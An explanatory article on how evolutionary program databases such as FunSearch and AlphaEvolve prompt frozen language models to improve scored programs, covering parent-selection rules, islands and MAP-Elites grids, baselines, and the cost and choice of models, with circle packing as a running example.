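# Evolutionary program databases around frozen language models: how they work and what they add to the model

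## What these systems are and what they are compared with

An evolutionary program database is a store of scored computer programs that a search procedure uses to prompt a language model. The procedure takes a few programs from the store and asks the model to improve on them. Other software then runs what the model writes, scores it and adds it to the store. Google DeepMind built the two best-known systems, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, and used them to improve on published results in mathematics and on code in Google's data centres. The same language model may do much worse when someone just asks it for a solution. How much of that difference comes from the database depends on what it is compared with, and "the model on its own" can mean several things.

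### The parts

A language model is a program that continues text one fragment at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. The text a user supplies is the prompt, and one complete output is a sample. The software picks each fragment partly at random, so a prompt that asks for a program can produce a different one each time.

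A frozen model is one whose weights do not change during the search. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, which used a publicly accessible model for writing code and gave it no further training on the problems. Only the prompts changed during the search, because the database had better programs to put in them. A search of this kind therefore stores all its progress in the database.

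The evaluator is code that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. A person writes it before the search begins. It guards against the plausible but wrong code that language models produce. In FunSearch, it discards any program that exceeds its time or memory limit or returns an invalid result. Because the method needs such an evaluator, it is restricted to problems that Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe as "easy to evaluate" and "hard to solve".

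These parts work together to carry out evolutionary search, an older method that keeps a population of candidates, makes altered copies of some of them, and favours the better ones when choosing what to copy next. Here the candidates are programs, and the language model makes the alterations.

### Twenty-six circles in a square

A common test for these systems is to place 26 circles inside a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles may differ in size, but they may not overlap or cross the square's edges.

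A solution is a list of 78 numbers, three for each circle: the coordinates xᵢ and yᵢ of its centre, and its radius rᵢ. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, write the rules as inequalities. Circle i lies inside the square if

rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ,

and circles i and j do not overlap if

(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)².

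To check a proposed list, a computer therefore tests 104 inequalities for the edges and 325 for the pairs, then adds up the 26 radii. This is almost instant, and the check is the same wherever the list came from.

Finding a good list is much harder. An obvious first try is a grid of five rows of five circles, each with radius 0.1, for a sum of 2.5. The 26th circle fits in a gap between four others with a radius of about 0.041, which raises the sum to 2.541. The best arrangement in Packomania, an online table of packing records, reaches 2.635983. It does not use the grid, has no symmetry, and cannot be produced by a simple rule. Enlarging one circle forces its neighbours to shrink or move, and an arrangement that every small change makes worse can still be well short of the best one. Mathematicians call such problems nonconvex.

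It is also unknown whether 2.635983 is the maximum. The circles' total area cannot exceed the area of the square, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when they are all equal. The sum therefore cannot exceed √(26/π), or about 2.877, which is well above the record. Berthold and colleagues report that proofs of optimality exist only for some trivial cases of the problem.

### One turn of the loop

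The search usually prompts the model for a program that computes the 78 numbers rather than for the numbers themselves. The user first supplies an evaluator and a starting program that already works. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* warns customers that a description in words is not enough. The user also marks which part of the code the model may change; the rest, called the skeleton, stays fixed. These choices determine the search space, which is the set of solutions the search can reach.

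For the circles, *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reprints the starting program from OpenEvolve, an open imitation of AlphaEvolve. The program puts one circle in the middle of the square, eight in a ring around it and sixteen in an outer ring, which accounts for 25 of them. It first gives each circle the largest radius that the nearest edge allows. Then it goes through the pairs, and wherever two circles overlap, it shrinks both in the same proportion until they touch. For example, two circles of radius 0.15 with centres 0.2 apart would each shrink to 0.1. The result is a valid packing, but the program does not search for the best radii or centres.

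*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) gives the loop in six lines of pseudocode. First, the database picks a parent program to rewrite and a few other stored programs as inspiration. The selection rules differ between systems, but all must balance high scores against variety.

Next the system builds a prompt from the parent program, usually with its score, the other programs, and instructions. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) prints OpenEvolve's instructions for the circle problem. They address the model as an expert mathematician, give AlphaEvolve's result of 2.635, and include geometric hints, for instance that circles often form hexagonal patterns where they are densest and that perfect symmetry may not be best. Such hints are human knowledge, and Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* that the same system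 with the same settings succeeded more often when its prompt contained expert hints.

The model then writes a change to the program. In AlphaEvolve, this is normally a set of edits, each giving a passage to find and its replacement, but the model can also be prompted to rewrite the whole program. Suppose the model replaces the shrinking rule with linear programming, a standard method that finds the largest possible sum of radii once the centres are fixed. The system applies this edit to the parent to produce a new program, the child.

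The evaluator runs the child, tests the inequalities on its output and returns the sum of the radii. If the packing is valid, the child goes into the database with its score and may become a parent. A later prompt might show it beside a program that places the centres better, and the model might combine the two.

Most rewrites can be useless as long as a few are useful, because the evaluator separates them, so these systems run the loop many times. Romera-Paredes and colleagues drew about a million samples for their FunSearch results, typically with 15 processes requesting programs from the model and 150 scoring them in parallel. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve, which uses stronger models, usually draws thousands.

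### From genetic programming to a cloud service

Researchers were evolving programs long before language models could write them. In genetic programming, a person designs a fixed set of operations that alter a program or splice two together. Good operations are hard to design and tend to suit only one kind of problem. A model trained on large amounts of human code can propose changes without such a set, and several groups had tried this, on simulated robots among other things, before Google DeepMind announced *FunSearch* on 14 December 2023 (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023). FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines. Its successor, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), announced on 14 May 2025, evolves whole files in many programming languages. Google did not release AlphaEvolve's code, and others soon wrote open versions, including Asankhaya Sharma's OpenEvolve (2025), Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve*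 (2025) and *CodeEvolve* (2025). Google offered AlphaEvolve to some cloud customers as a private preview in December 2025 and announced its general release on 9 July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

### What "the model unaided" can mean

If a system of this kind finds a packing that nobody had found before, learning what the database contributed requires comparing the result with what the same model does without the database. There are at least four ways to set up that comparison.

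The simplest baseline is to prompt the model once and score the one program it writes. This resembles how many people use a language model, but it is a poor measure of what the model can do, because samples vary and one bad program may be bad luck.

One can also take many answers and choose among them without an evaluator. A majority vote often helps on questions with one short correct answer. Gideoni and colleagues used votes among five or ten answers on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Voting is little use for the circle-packing problem, because independently written programs will rarely produce the same packing. Picking one of the programs at random is, on average, no better than asking the model once.

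Repeated sampling means drawing many answers from a model, scoring each one and keeping the best. Gideoni and colleagues call it IID random sampling, for "independent and identically distributed", because every request is the same and no answer influences another. Novikov and colleagues ran a version of it as an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure its contribution. In their "No evolution" condition, the model received the same initial program every time, even if later programs were better.

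Some arithmetic shows how far apart these baselines can lie. If a single sample reaches a given score with probability p, then at least one of n independent samples reaches it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p, the chance that one sample succeeds, is 0.001, a single answer will almost certainly fail. With 1,000 independent, scored samples, the chance of at least one success is 63%, and with 3,000 it is 95%. When a database search of several thousand samples is compared with a single answer, the gain credited to the database may therefore come entirely from the evaluator and the number of samples.

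If p is one in a billion, a few thousand identical requests will almost certainly fail, but a database could still succeed because it changes the request. Once it holds a partial solution, the model only has to supply the next step, and ten fairly likely steps may lead to a program that the model would almost never write in a single attempt. Novikov and colleagues report that one of AlphaEvolve's programs for finding faster matrix multiplication went through 15 successive mutations. That history alone does not show whether the model could have written an equally good program directly. Testing that requires a comparison with repeated sampling.

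In the remaining baseline, the model works as an agent that receives its own scores. It writes a program, runs the evaluator, reads the result and tries again, all within one session. Unlike repeated sampling, it has feedback and a record of its earlier attempts, but it has no separate store from which a selection rule picks parents. The agent may keep working on an early idea long after a fresh start would have been better. In principle, this is the hardest of the four baselines to beat, because the database adds only a population and the rules for choosing from it.

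Some methods fall between these categories. In sequential conditioned sampling (Gideoni and colleagues' term), the model writes a batch of programs, and the prompts for the next batch include a random subset of those that ran successfully. Higher-scoring programs are no more likely to be chosen. The method has three settings of its own to adjust, while ShinkaEvolve has tens.

A fair comparison gives the evolutionary system and any baseline the same budget, which can be measured in samples, money or evaluator runs. Prompts that include earlier programs are longer and cost more, so the same number of samples can cost different amounts. For some problems the evaluator costs more to run than the model, so the number of evaluator runs matters more than the model's price.

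A fifth baseline is the record in the literature, which differs from the others because it reflects whatever methods and effort other people happened to apply. A weak model can remain below the record even when a database improves it enormously, and a strong model might pass an old record by repeated sampling alone. Circle packing shows how such a record changes. David Cantrell found most of the best-known packings for this family of problems in about 2011. Novikov and colleagues give 2.634 as the figure to beat for 26 circles and report 2.635 for AlphaEvolve. Packomania added a packing with a sum of 2.635977 on 24 July 2026 and replaced it three days later with the present 2.635983. Berthold and colleagues have improved on some of AlphaEvolve's packings using general-purpose optimisation software and no language model.

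## How the database stores programs and chooses parents

A program database helps the model only through the earlier programs in each prompt, so its value depends on which programs it keeps and which it picks as parents. FunSearch's rules are the easiest to study because Romera-Paredes and colleagues published pseudocode for the database with all its settings, and Google DeepMind released a Python version. Google has disclosed much less about AlphaEvolve.

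### Islands and clusters in FunSearch

FunSearch splits its database into ten islands, sub-populations that evolve separately. Every island starts with a copy of the user's program. To build a prompt, the database picks one island uniformly at random and takes the parent programs only from that island. The model writes four programs for each prompt, and the database adds any that pass the evaluator to the same island.

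The evaluator runs each program on several inputs. In the pseudocode, a program enters the database if it gets a valid score on at least one of them, even if it fails on the others. The evaluator rejects any program that calls one of its parents.

Each island groups its programs into clusters, with all the programs that have exactly the same scores on every test input in one cluster. For example, one of FunSearch's problems was to build large cap sets, which are sets of points in n dimensions, with three possible positions along each, in which no three points lie on a line. Suppose the evaluator runs each program in four and in six dimensions and returns the sizes of the two sets. If programs A and B both build sets of 20 and 110 points, they go into the same cluster, even if their code is completely different. If program C builds sets of 18 and 112 points, it goes into another cluster.

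Clusters stop a common kind of program from crowding out a rare one. If an island holds a thousand programs with A's scores and only one with C's, a random choice among programs would almost always miss C. FunSearch chooses between clusters first, so the thousand programs count as a single option. It compares clusters by an overall score. Romera-Paredes and colleagues give the mean over the inputs as an example, and by that measure the two clusters tie at 65. The released code instead uses the score on the last input, which would put C's cluster ahead by 112 to 110.

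### A nearly greedy choice of parents

FunSearch chooses between clusters with a softmax, a formula that turns scores into probabilities. The probability of choosing cluster i, whose overall score is sᵢ, is

Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over all the clusters on the island. T is the temperature. A high temperature makes the probabilities nearly equal, and a low one concentrates them on the best cluster. In FunSearch, the temperature depends on n, the number of programs that the island has stored so far:

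T = T₀ (1 − (n mod N)/N), with T₀ = 0.1 and N = 30,000.

Here n mod N is the remainder after dividing n by N. The temperature starts at 0.1, falls to 0.05 by the 15,000th program and is close to zero just before the 30,000th. It then jumps back to 0.1, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose an island has one cluster with a score of 500 and another with 501. At a given temperature, the ratio of their probabilities depends only on the difference between the scores. At the highest temperature the ratio is exp(1/0.1) = e¹⁰, so the better cluster is about 22,000 times as likely to supply a parent. Even if a hundred clusters scored 500, together they would supply fewer than one parent in 200 at that temperature. Halfway through the cycle the ratio is e²⁰, or about 485 million.

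Over a real run, this means the second-best cluster hardly ever supplies another parent. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that 15 copies of StarCoder, an open language model for code, would take two days to generate two million programs. At that rate, each island receives at most 17,000 programs in four hours, from about 4,200 prompts. With two parents per prompt, a lone cluster with a score of 500 would supply an average of 0.4 parents in that time, even if the temperature never fell. Selection inside an island is therefore close to greedy. Fitness uniform optimisation, an older method that also groups candidates by score, avoids this by choosing every group equally often.

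How greedy the rule is depends on the units of the score, so the same temperature can leave almost no variety on one problem and only weakly favor better programs on another. FunSearch used the same temperature settings for all its problems and changed only the evaluator's settings, such as time and memory limits. Cap-set sizes are whole numbers, so different sizes differ by at least one, and at T = 0.1 the rule almost always chooses the larger. In circle packing, the simple grid scores 2.541 and the best-known packing 2.636, so at T = 0.1 the rule would choose the record packing only 2.6 times as often as the grid. After 27,000 programs, when T has fallen to 0.01, it would choose the record about 13,000 times as often.

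The database draws two clusters in this way and takes one program from each. It puts the lower-scoring program first in the prompt, with a name ending in "v0", and the higher-scoring one second, with a name ending in "v1". The prompt ends with the header of an empty function, "v2", for the model to complete. In the released code, a comment describes each version after the first as an improvement on the one before, which encourages the model to continue the trend. The first prompts contain only one program because each island starts with a single cluster.

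Romera-Paredes and colleagues use two parents so that the model can spot patterns across programs and combine them. But the released code can draw the same cluster twice, and it nearly always does when one cluster's score is a full point higher than the others. The prompt then contains two programs with identical scores, or even the same program twice, and the comment calling the second an improvement is false. The two programs may still contain different ideas, since programs in a cluster need only have equal scores.

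### A misprint in the rule for short programs

Once it has chosen a cluster, FunSearch favours the shorter programs in it. The formula in the Romera-Paredes and colleagues supplement does the opposite. It defines ℓᵢ as minus the length of program i in characters, rescales it as

ℓ̃ᵢ = (ℓᵢ − min ℓ) / (max ℓ + 10⁻⁶),

and gives each program a weight of exp(ℓ̃ᵢ). Take two programs of 200 and 400 characters, so that ℓ is −200 and −400. The numerator is 200 for the short program and 0 for the long one, but the denominator is about −200. The short program therefore gets ℓ̃ = −1 and a weight of 0.37, while the long one gets ℓ̃ = 0 and a weight of 1. The database would choose the short program only 27% of the time.

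The released code rescales the lengths before negating them. This gives the short program a weight of 1 and the long one a weight of exp(−200/400), or 0.61, so the code chooses the short program 62% of the time. This matches the written description of the method, so the printed formula is probably a misprint.

Even in the correct version, the preference is mild, since the shortest program in a cluster is at most e (about 2.7) times as likely to be chosen as the longest. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that a bias towards concise programs was key to FunSearch's success on large problems. This rule can account for only part of that bias in any one choice, although a small preference can add up over many generations.

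### Resets every four hours

If each island soon settles on one leading cluster, variety must come from differences between islands. FunSearch manages those differences with a reset every four hours.

The database ranks the ten islands by the score of their best program, adding random noise of about one millionth to each score to break ties. It then deletes every program on the five lowest islands. For each emptied island, it picks one of the five surviving islands at random and copies that island's best program into it, or the oldest if several tie for best. The emptied island restarts from this single program, with its temperature reset to 0.1.

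Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare the islands to separate experiments. A single large experiment can end up with mostly programs that are hard to rewrite or combine into better ones. With ten smaller experiments, the system can abandon the stalled ones and give the successful ones more time. When they ran FunSearch with one island on a related problem, it found large solutions but never a complete one.

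Resets can, however, discard promising programs. Each reset deletes half the islands, even if all ten are still improving, and the choice depends only on each island's best program at that moment. An island that has begun a slower but better approach may be deleted just before that approach produces its best results. The copied program also arrives without the other programs from its island.

Each reset also makes the islands more closely related. After the first reset, all ten descend from at most five of the original islands. If the surviving islands were chosen at random, two islands picked at random would trace back to the same island after an average of about six resets, or roughly a day. Because survivors are chosen by score, this probably happens sooner. The islands can diverge again after each copy, but late in a long run they are no longer ten independent attempts.

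### Keeping the best program of each kind

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, a method that protects variety more directly. The user chooses a few features of solutions and divides each into ranges to form a grid. Each cell keeps only the best solution with that combination of features. In the paper's example, the score is a robot's speed and the features are its height and weight, so the method looks for the fastest tall, light robot, the fastest short, heavy one, and so on.

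The basic version starts by placing some random solutions in the grid. It then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, makes an altered copy of the solution there, and measures the copy's score and features. The copy goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or if the copy scores higher than the solution already there. Otherwise, the search discards it.

The grid below shows how this might work for programs that pack circles. The features are the code's length and its difference from other stored programs. The scores are invented.

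| | Similar to others | Somewhat different | Very different |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short | 2.541 | empty | 2.38 |
| Medium | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.45 |
| Long | 2.63 | 2.59 | empty |

Suppose the model writes a medium-length program that is very different from the others and scores 2.47. It replaces the program in its cell, which scores 2.45, even though five others in the grid score higher. If the model then writes a long program that resembles the others and scores 2.62, the database discards it, because the only stored program with a better score is in the same cell. The database would keep a long, very different program even if it scored 2.1, because that cell is empty.

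A plain list of the seven best programs would instead accept the program at 2.62 and drop the one at 2.38. After enough rewrites of the leader, the list might contain little except close relatives of the program at 2.63. *CodeEvolve* includes a list of this kind as a "naive" alternative to the grid. It also has a version of MAP-Elites that replaces the rectangular cells with a fixed set of reference points and assigns each program to the nearest one.

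Basic MAP-Elites also chooses parents without regard to score. Each of the seven programs above has a one-in-seven chance, whether it scores 2.63 or 2.38. This uses many samples on weak programs, which is worthwhile only if some of them lead to strong ones. Mouret and Clune argue that weak programs often do, because the best route to a good solution in one cell may start from a distant cell. They report that the method found better solutions overall than other search algorithms in designing neural networks and soft robots, though they describe their data as preliminary. Their method altered candidates at random, whereas a language model can make larger and better-informed changes, so the benefit may differ when evolving programs.

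The grid also preserves only the kinds of variety that its features measure. For example, a grid that sorts programs by length could keep nine programs that all use the same idea. A program's difference from the others is an awkward feature to use because it changes as the other programs change. A program that was unusual when it entered the grid may resemble many others an hour later.

A database can combine islands and grids. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves methods for ranking search results, gives each island its own grid, whose two features are code length and edit distance from the other programs. Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. At regular intervals, each island sends copies of its best programs to its neighbours. Unlike a FunSearch reset, this lets the receiving island keep its other programs. The designer must decide which islands to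 connect. *CodeEvolve* can arrange them in a ring, connect every island to every other, or allow no copying.

### What Google discloses about AlphaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve's database in one paragraph. The database mainly serves to bring earlier ideas back into later prompts. They say its algorithm is "inspired by a combination of" MAP-Elites and island models.

Novikov and colleagues do not say how many islands there are, which features define the grid, how finely it divides them, or when programs move between islands. They also leave out the probabilities for choosing a parent and the rule for choosing the other programs included in the prompt as inspiration. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes this lack of detail, then describes OpenEvolve's solution, which keeps a separate grid on each island. A later paper on AlphaEvolve, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*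 (2025), refers readers to Novikov and colleagues for details.

Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, which documents the commercial service, describes "evolution settings" that control "island-model reseeding and parent sampling probabilities". "Reseeding" suggests something like FunSearch's resets, but the only setting users can change is the probability of choosing a parent from the Pareto frontier rather than by what the reference calls standard fitness-based selection, which it does not explain.

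When an evaluator returns several scores, the database can choose parents from the Pareto frontier. A program is on the frontier if every program that beats it on one score does worse on another. Suppose program A is 95% accurate and takes 40 milliseconds, B is 93% accurate and takes 30, and C is 92% accurate and takes 35. A and B are on the frontier, because A is more accurate and B is faster. C is not, because B is both faster and more accurate. Choosing parents from the frontier keeps programs with different strengths in the prompts. Novikov and colleagues found that optimising several scores often improved results even when they cared about only one. They suggest that programs that do well by different measures tend to have different structures, which gives the model more varied examples.

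Google Cloud recommends using no more than three to five scores. With many more, almost every program would be best at some combination of them, so the Pareto frontier would exclude few programs. Users with a single score have to switch off the Pareto setting.

Google Cloud also calls AlphaEvolve a "monotonic hill-climbing algorithm", which probably means only that it treats higher scores as better. The phrase appears in advice to reverse the sign of any quantity that users want to minimise. A strictly monotonic hill-climbing algorithm moves only to better solutions, which would leave no role for islands or a grid.

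These rules can do less in a short run. The service generates 100 programs by default, though users can request up to 100,000. In a run of 100 programs, FunSearch's temperature would barely change, and a ten-by-ten grid would stay mostly empty. Google may use different settings for short runs, but it has not published them.

Customers cannot inspect these rules. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* lists the database among the parts Google provides. Customers can retrieve the programs and their scores, but these do not reveal the selection rule. Outside researchers therefore have to test open imitations, whose databases are partly guesses at AlphaEvolve's design. Even if an imitation's database adds little to a model, AlphaEvolve's might add more.

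### How the search gets stuck

A program database can fail through premature convergence, where the population comes to resemble one good program before the search has found a better approach. *RankEvolve* warns that always rewriting the best program would quickly stall the search. When scores are whole numbers, FunSearch's rule comes close to always choosing the best program on each island. Its resets help only if some island has found something better. If all ten are stuck at the same score, a reset empties five at random and refills them with programs from the other five. Romera-Paredes and colleagues needed 140 runs on the eight-dimensional cap set problem to reach their record size four times, so most runs stalled short of it despite the islands.

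Duplicates can produce the same result. A language model often writes nearly the same program many times, and FunSearch's released code does not check for copies before storing them. Clusters limit the damage when scores are whole numbers, because copies have identical scores. They work less well with decimals, because two almost identical circle-packing programs might score 2.6300001 and 2.6300002 and land in separate clusters. If a thousand such programs each had their own cluster, a different program scoring 2.60 would supply fewer than one parent in a thousand at T = 0.1, compared with 43% if the thousand shared a cluster.

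Copying programs between islands also creates duplicates, since a successful program could spread from island to island until every one had a copy. *RankEvolve* prevents this by letting each program migrate only once. In a MAP-Elites grid, near-copies usually land in the same cell, where only the best survives.

A high-scoring parent can also fail to lead to better programs. Mouret and Clune call a problem deceptive if the search has to pass through worse solutions to reach better ones. The five-by-five grid of circles is an example. A short program can produce the grid and score 2.541, but small adjustments will not turn the grid into the best-known packing. A program that scatters the circles and then moves them step by step might score only 2.45 at first, yet a few rewrites of its search method could take it past 2.6. Choosing parents only by their current scores favors the grid program.

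One response, called novelty search, is to ignore the score and reward only solutions that differ from earlier ones. It can beat ordinary search on deceptive problems, but Mouret and Clune note that it works poorly when there are very many ways to be different. MAP-Elites is a compromise because it lets a weak program survive if it is the best of its kind. It would keep the scattering program if the program's features put it in a different cell from the grid program.

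FunSearch has no equivalent protection within an island, and its database does not record how a parent's children turned out. If the model has rewritten a program thousands of times without improving it, those failures do not lower the program's chance of being chosen as a parent again.

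## How the model rewrites programs, and how much the choice of model matters

The database supplies the parent programs, and the model has to improve on them. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve prompt their models very differently. Google DeepMind also reports that larger models did not help FunSearch, while AlphaEvolve improves with stronger ones.

### Completing a function

FunSearch shows the model little except code. In the cap set problem, the model can change only a function called "priority", which takes a point and returns a number. The rest of the program, called the skeleton, starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that does not complete a line. The prompt shows two earlier versions of the function for the model to improve on, but leaves out their scores. According to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, a user who knows something about the problem can add that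 knowledge as comments, helper functions or imported packages.

### Editing a file

Novikov and colleagues illustrate AlphaEvolve's prompt format with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt starts with an instruction to act as an expert software developer. It then shows an earlier program, which classifies 79.6% of images correctly, and the parent program, which reaches 86.2%, followed by the rules for writing edits and a request for a new idea. Users can add equations, code or whole research papers. They can also supply alternative wordings for parts of the prompt, and AlphaEvolve picks among them at random, so the same parent can produce different prompts.

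The model's reply begins with its reasons: the network has only three blocks of layers, and a larger one could learn more complex features. The first of its two edits replaces the three lines that define the blocks with six lines. The second changes the training algorithm from Adam to AdamW, a variant that also discourages large weights.

The old code quoted in each edit must match the parent exactly, so one wrong character can make the edit unusable. But edits let the model change ten lines of a long file without copying hundreds of others, which shortens the output and avoids accidental changes. Rewriting the whole program works better for short programs and complete redesigns.

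AlphaEvolve can evolve its instructions as well as its programs. In an extra step, the model generates instructions and background for later prompts, and the system keeps these "meta prompts" in a separate database. For circle packing, a meta prompt might be an instruction to adjust the centres and radii together. When Novikov and colleagues switched this feature off in their search for faster matrix multiplication, the results were worse for the same computing budget. They made this comparison only on that problem.

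### Sharing the work among several models

AlphaEvolve splits its requests between two models, an arrangement called an ensemble. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and supplies many candidates, while the slower, more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplies better ones.

OpenEvolve picks a model for each request with probabilities that the user sets. ShinkaEvolve instead learns which models to favour. *MadEvolve* (2026), which evolves algorithms for cosmology, adopts the same approach and treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler must work out which of several slot machines pays best while still playing. A common rule, UCB1, picks the model with the highest value of

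x̄ᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ),

where x̄ᵢ is the average reward from model i so far, nᵢ is the number of requests it has received, and n is the total for all models. The reward is the improvement over the parent program. Suppose model A has averaged 0.5 over 80 requests and model B 0.3 over 20. A's value is 0.84 and B's is 0.98, so the next request goes to B, because the system knows less about it.

A bandit can also adapt as the best choice of model changes during a run. *MadEvolve* reports that cheap models are often good enough early on, but that stronger models help once the code is already well optimised. The RelayEvolve system, described in *SpecEvo* (2026), follows this pattern by starting several searches with cheap models and then having a frontier model continue from a selection of their programs.

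On circle packing, *ShinkaEvolve* reports better results from an ensemble that uses each model equally often throughout than from a single model, and the best results when a bandit algorithm adjusts how often each model is used. The single model was GPT-5-nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, so the ensembles may have done better because they included stronger models rather than because they were more varied.

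*Formally Verified Code Synthesis for Structured Data Translation* (2026) reports how much each model in a ShinkaEvolve ensemble contributed. GPT-5 received 33.7% of the requests and wrote 53.5% of the successful programs, while GPT-5-nano received 14.7% and wrote 4.2%. A request to GPT-5 was therefore about 5.6 times as likely to succeed. The bandit did not factor in price. If a request to GPT-5-nano costs less than about 18% of the price of a request to GPT-5, the smaller model produces more successful programs for the same money, although they may not be equally good.

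### Language models against random mutations

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested whether FunSearch needs a language model by running it on a problem called I(15,10) with two models and with no model. The task is to build an admissible set, a collection of digit strings that mathematicians use to combine small cap sets into large ones.

Each string has 15 digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and exactly ten are not zero. No two strings may have non-zero digits in the same ten positions. There are 3,003 ways to choose those positions, so a full set has 3,003 strings. Any three strings must also have some position where their digits are 0, 1 and 2, or two zeros and a 1, or two zeros and a 2, in any order. The test searched only for sets with a particular symmetry, which made the search space much smaller.

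Two of the five runs with Codey, a Google model for code and the default in FunSearch, found the full set. None of the five runs with StarCoder, which has 15 billion weights, found it, but they produced sets large enough to improve the earlier lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension.

This is weak evidence that Codey was better. If the two models were equally good and two of the ten runs succeeded, both successes would come from Codey 22% of the time by chance. Romera-Paredes and colleagues conclude that the exact model matters little if its training included enough code. The same caution applies to their test of prompts with one parent program instead of two, in which one run out of five found the full set.

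To test the search without a model, they wrote a procedure that inserted random operations into a program and deleted or changed existing ones. They tuned it so it could in principle reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, but kept having to add operations by hand. After more than 50 million programs, no run came within 240 strings of the full set.

The language model clearly mattered, and it replaced much manual work. But a set 240 strings short is still 92% complete, and the random procedure did better than Romera-Paredes and colleagues had expected. They attribute this to the skeleton and the evolutionary search, which were the same in every condition.

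### Why stronger models help AlphaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues say that FunSearch gets "no benefit from larger" models, while AlphaEvolve gains from the best models available. They tested the claim about AlphaEvolve on matrix multiplication by replacing its two-model ensemble with a single small model, which gave worse results for the same computing budget. This removed both the stronger model and the variety of having two, so the test cannot separate their effects.

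One likely reason for the difference is the size of the task. FunSearch's model writes only one short function, whereas AlphaEvolve's may have to change an optimiser, a loss function and their settings together, across hundreds of lines. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) gives this explanation some support. In its system for designing neural networks, the language model only makes simple changes to a tree that represents the network. Three models of different sizes all did well, and the smaller ones did slightly better. The paper suggests that such changes are easier than writing code, and that stronger models may be more likely to reuse designs they have memorised.

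FunSearch's prompts also contained little that a stronger model could use better than a weaker one. They didn't include research papers or multiple scores, so the ability to understand these gave a model no advantage.

How much the choice of model matters also depends on the number of samples. Suppose a strong model writes a useful program once in 1,000 attempts and a weak one once in 10,000. In a million samples, the strong model writes about 1,000 useful programs and the weak one about 100, and either may be enough. In 1,000 samples, the strong model will probably write at least one, while the weak model has about a 10% chance. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model for FunSearch over a better, slower one so that they could draw more samples. AlphaEvolve draws far fewer samples than FunSearch, so it depends more on the quality of each.

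### More calls to a cheaper model

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* compares two models in AlphaEvolve. The expensive one cost about 15 times as much per input token (a fragment of text) and 30 times as much per output token. The test problem, an autocorrelation inequality, concerns how small the maximum overlap between a function and its shifted mirror image can be. In 50 runs with the cheap model and 20 with the expensive one, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls.

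If the calls were equally long, twice as many calls to the cheaper model would cost only 7% to 13% as much as the calls to the stronger one. Running the cheaper model many times was the least expensive way to beat the published record, at a few dollars in total. That figure leaves out the evaluator, which runs for a fixed time on each program, so doubling the calls also doubles the evaluation cost. Where evaluation is expensive, the stronger model could be cheaper overall.

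*CodeEvolve* reports a similar trade-off for packing 26 circles. An open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, passed AlphaEvolve's score after about 900 calls and $6, while Gemini 2.5 needed about 400 calls and $35. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* compares models by arithmetic operations instead of money. Larger Qwen3 models did better with the same number of calls, but on one geometry problem the models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights performed almost identically with the same amount of computation.

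More calls do not always make up for a weaker model. In the comparison in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, the ratio of calls tended to rise on harder problems. On one of these, the Nikodym set problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set.

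### Does mixing in weaker models help?

The same AlphaEvolve study found that runs using only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheap ones. It suggests that a weaker model's ideas, though usually worse, add variety.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, found the opposite when they mixed models deliberately. They paired models that did about equally well unaided but differed in how often their rewrites improved on the parent. On a 60-city route-planning problem and a bin-packing problem, results got steadily worse as the weaker rewriter supplied a larger share of the programs. The effect was less consistent when the task was to improve prompts. Adding variety therefore has a drawback, since each call to the weaker rewriter leaves one fewer for the stronger.

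*Diversity over Scale* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) uses five small models, with 8 to 12 billion weights each, instead of choosing one in advance. Each model rewrites the current best program, and the system keeps the best rewrite if it is an improvement. The system stores that one program and a list of recent failures instead of a full database. On 22 machine-learning competitions, the five models together removed an average of 38.1% of the starting program's error, compared with 12.4% for Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights) and 41.4% for Qwen 3.5 (122 billion weights).

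In the ensemble, 59% of the improvements came from one small model rewriting another's program. But the ensemble was not significantly better than its best member, Qwen 3.5 9B, even though it wrote 1,000 programs per competition and each model working alone wrote only 200. Qwen's run cost $0.41 per competition and the ensemble's cost $1.42, so Qwen could have written more than three times as many programs for the same money. Nananukul and Kejriwal did not test Qwen with this larger budget.

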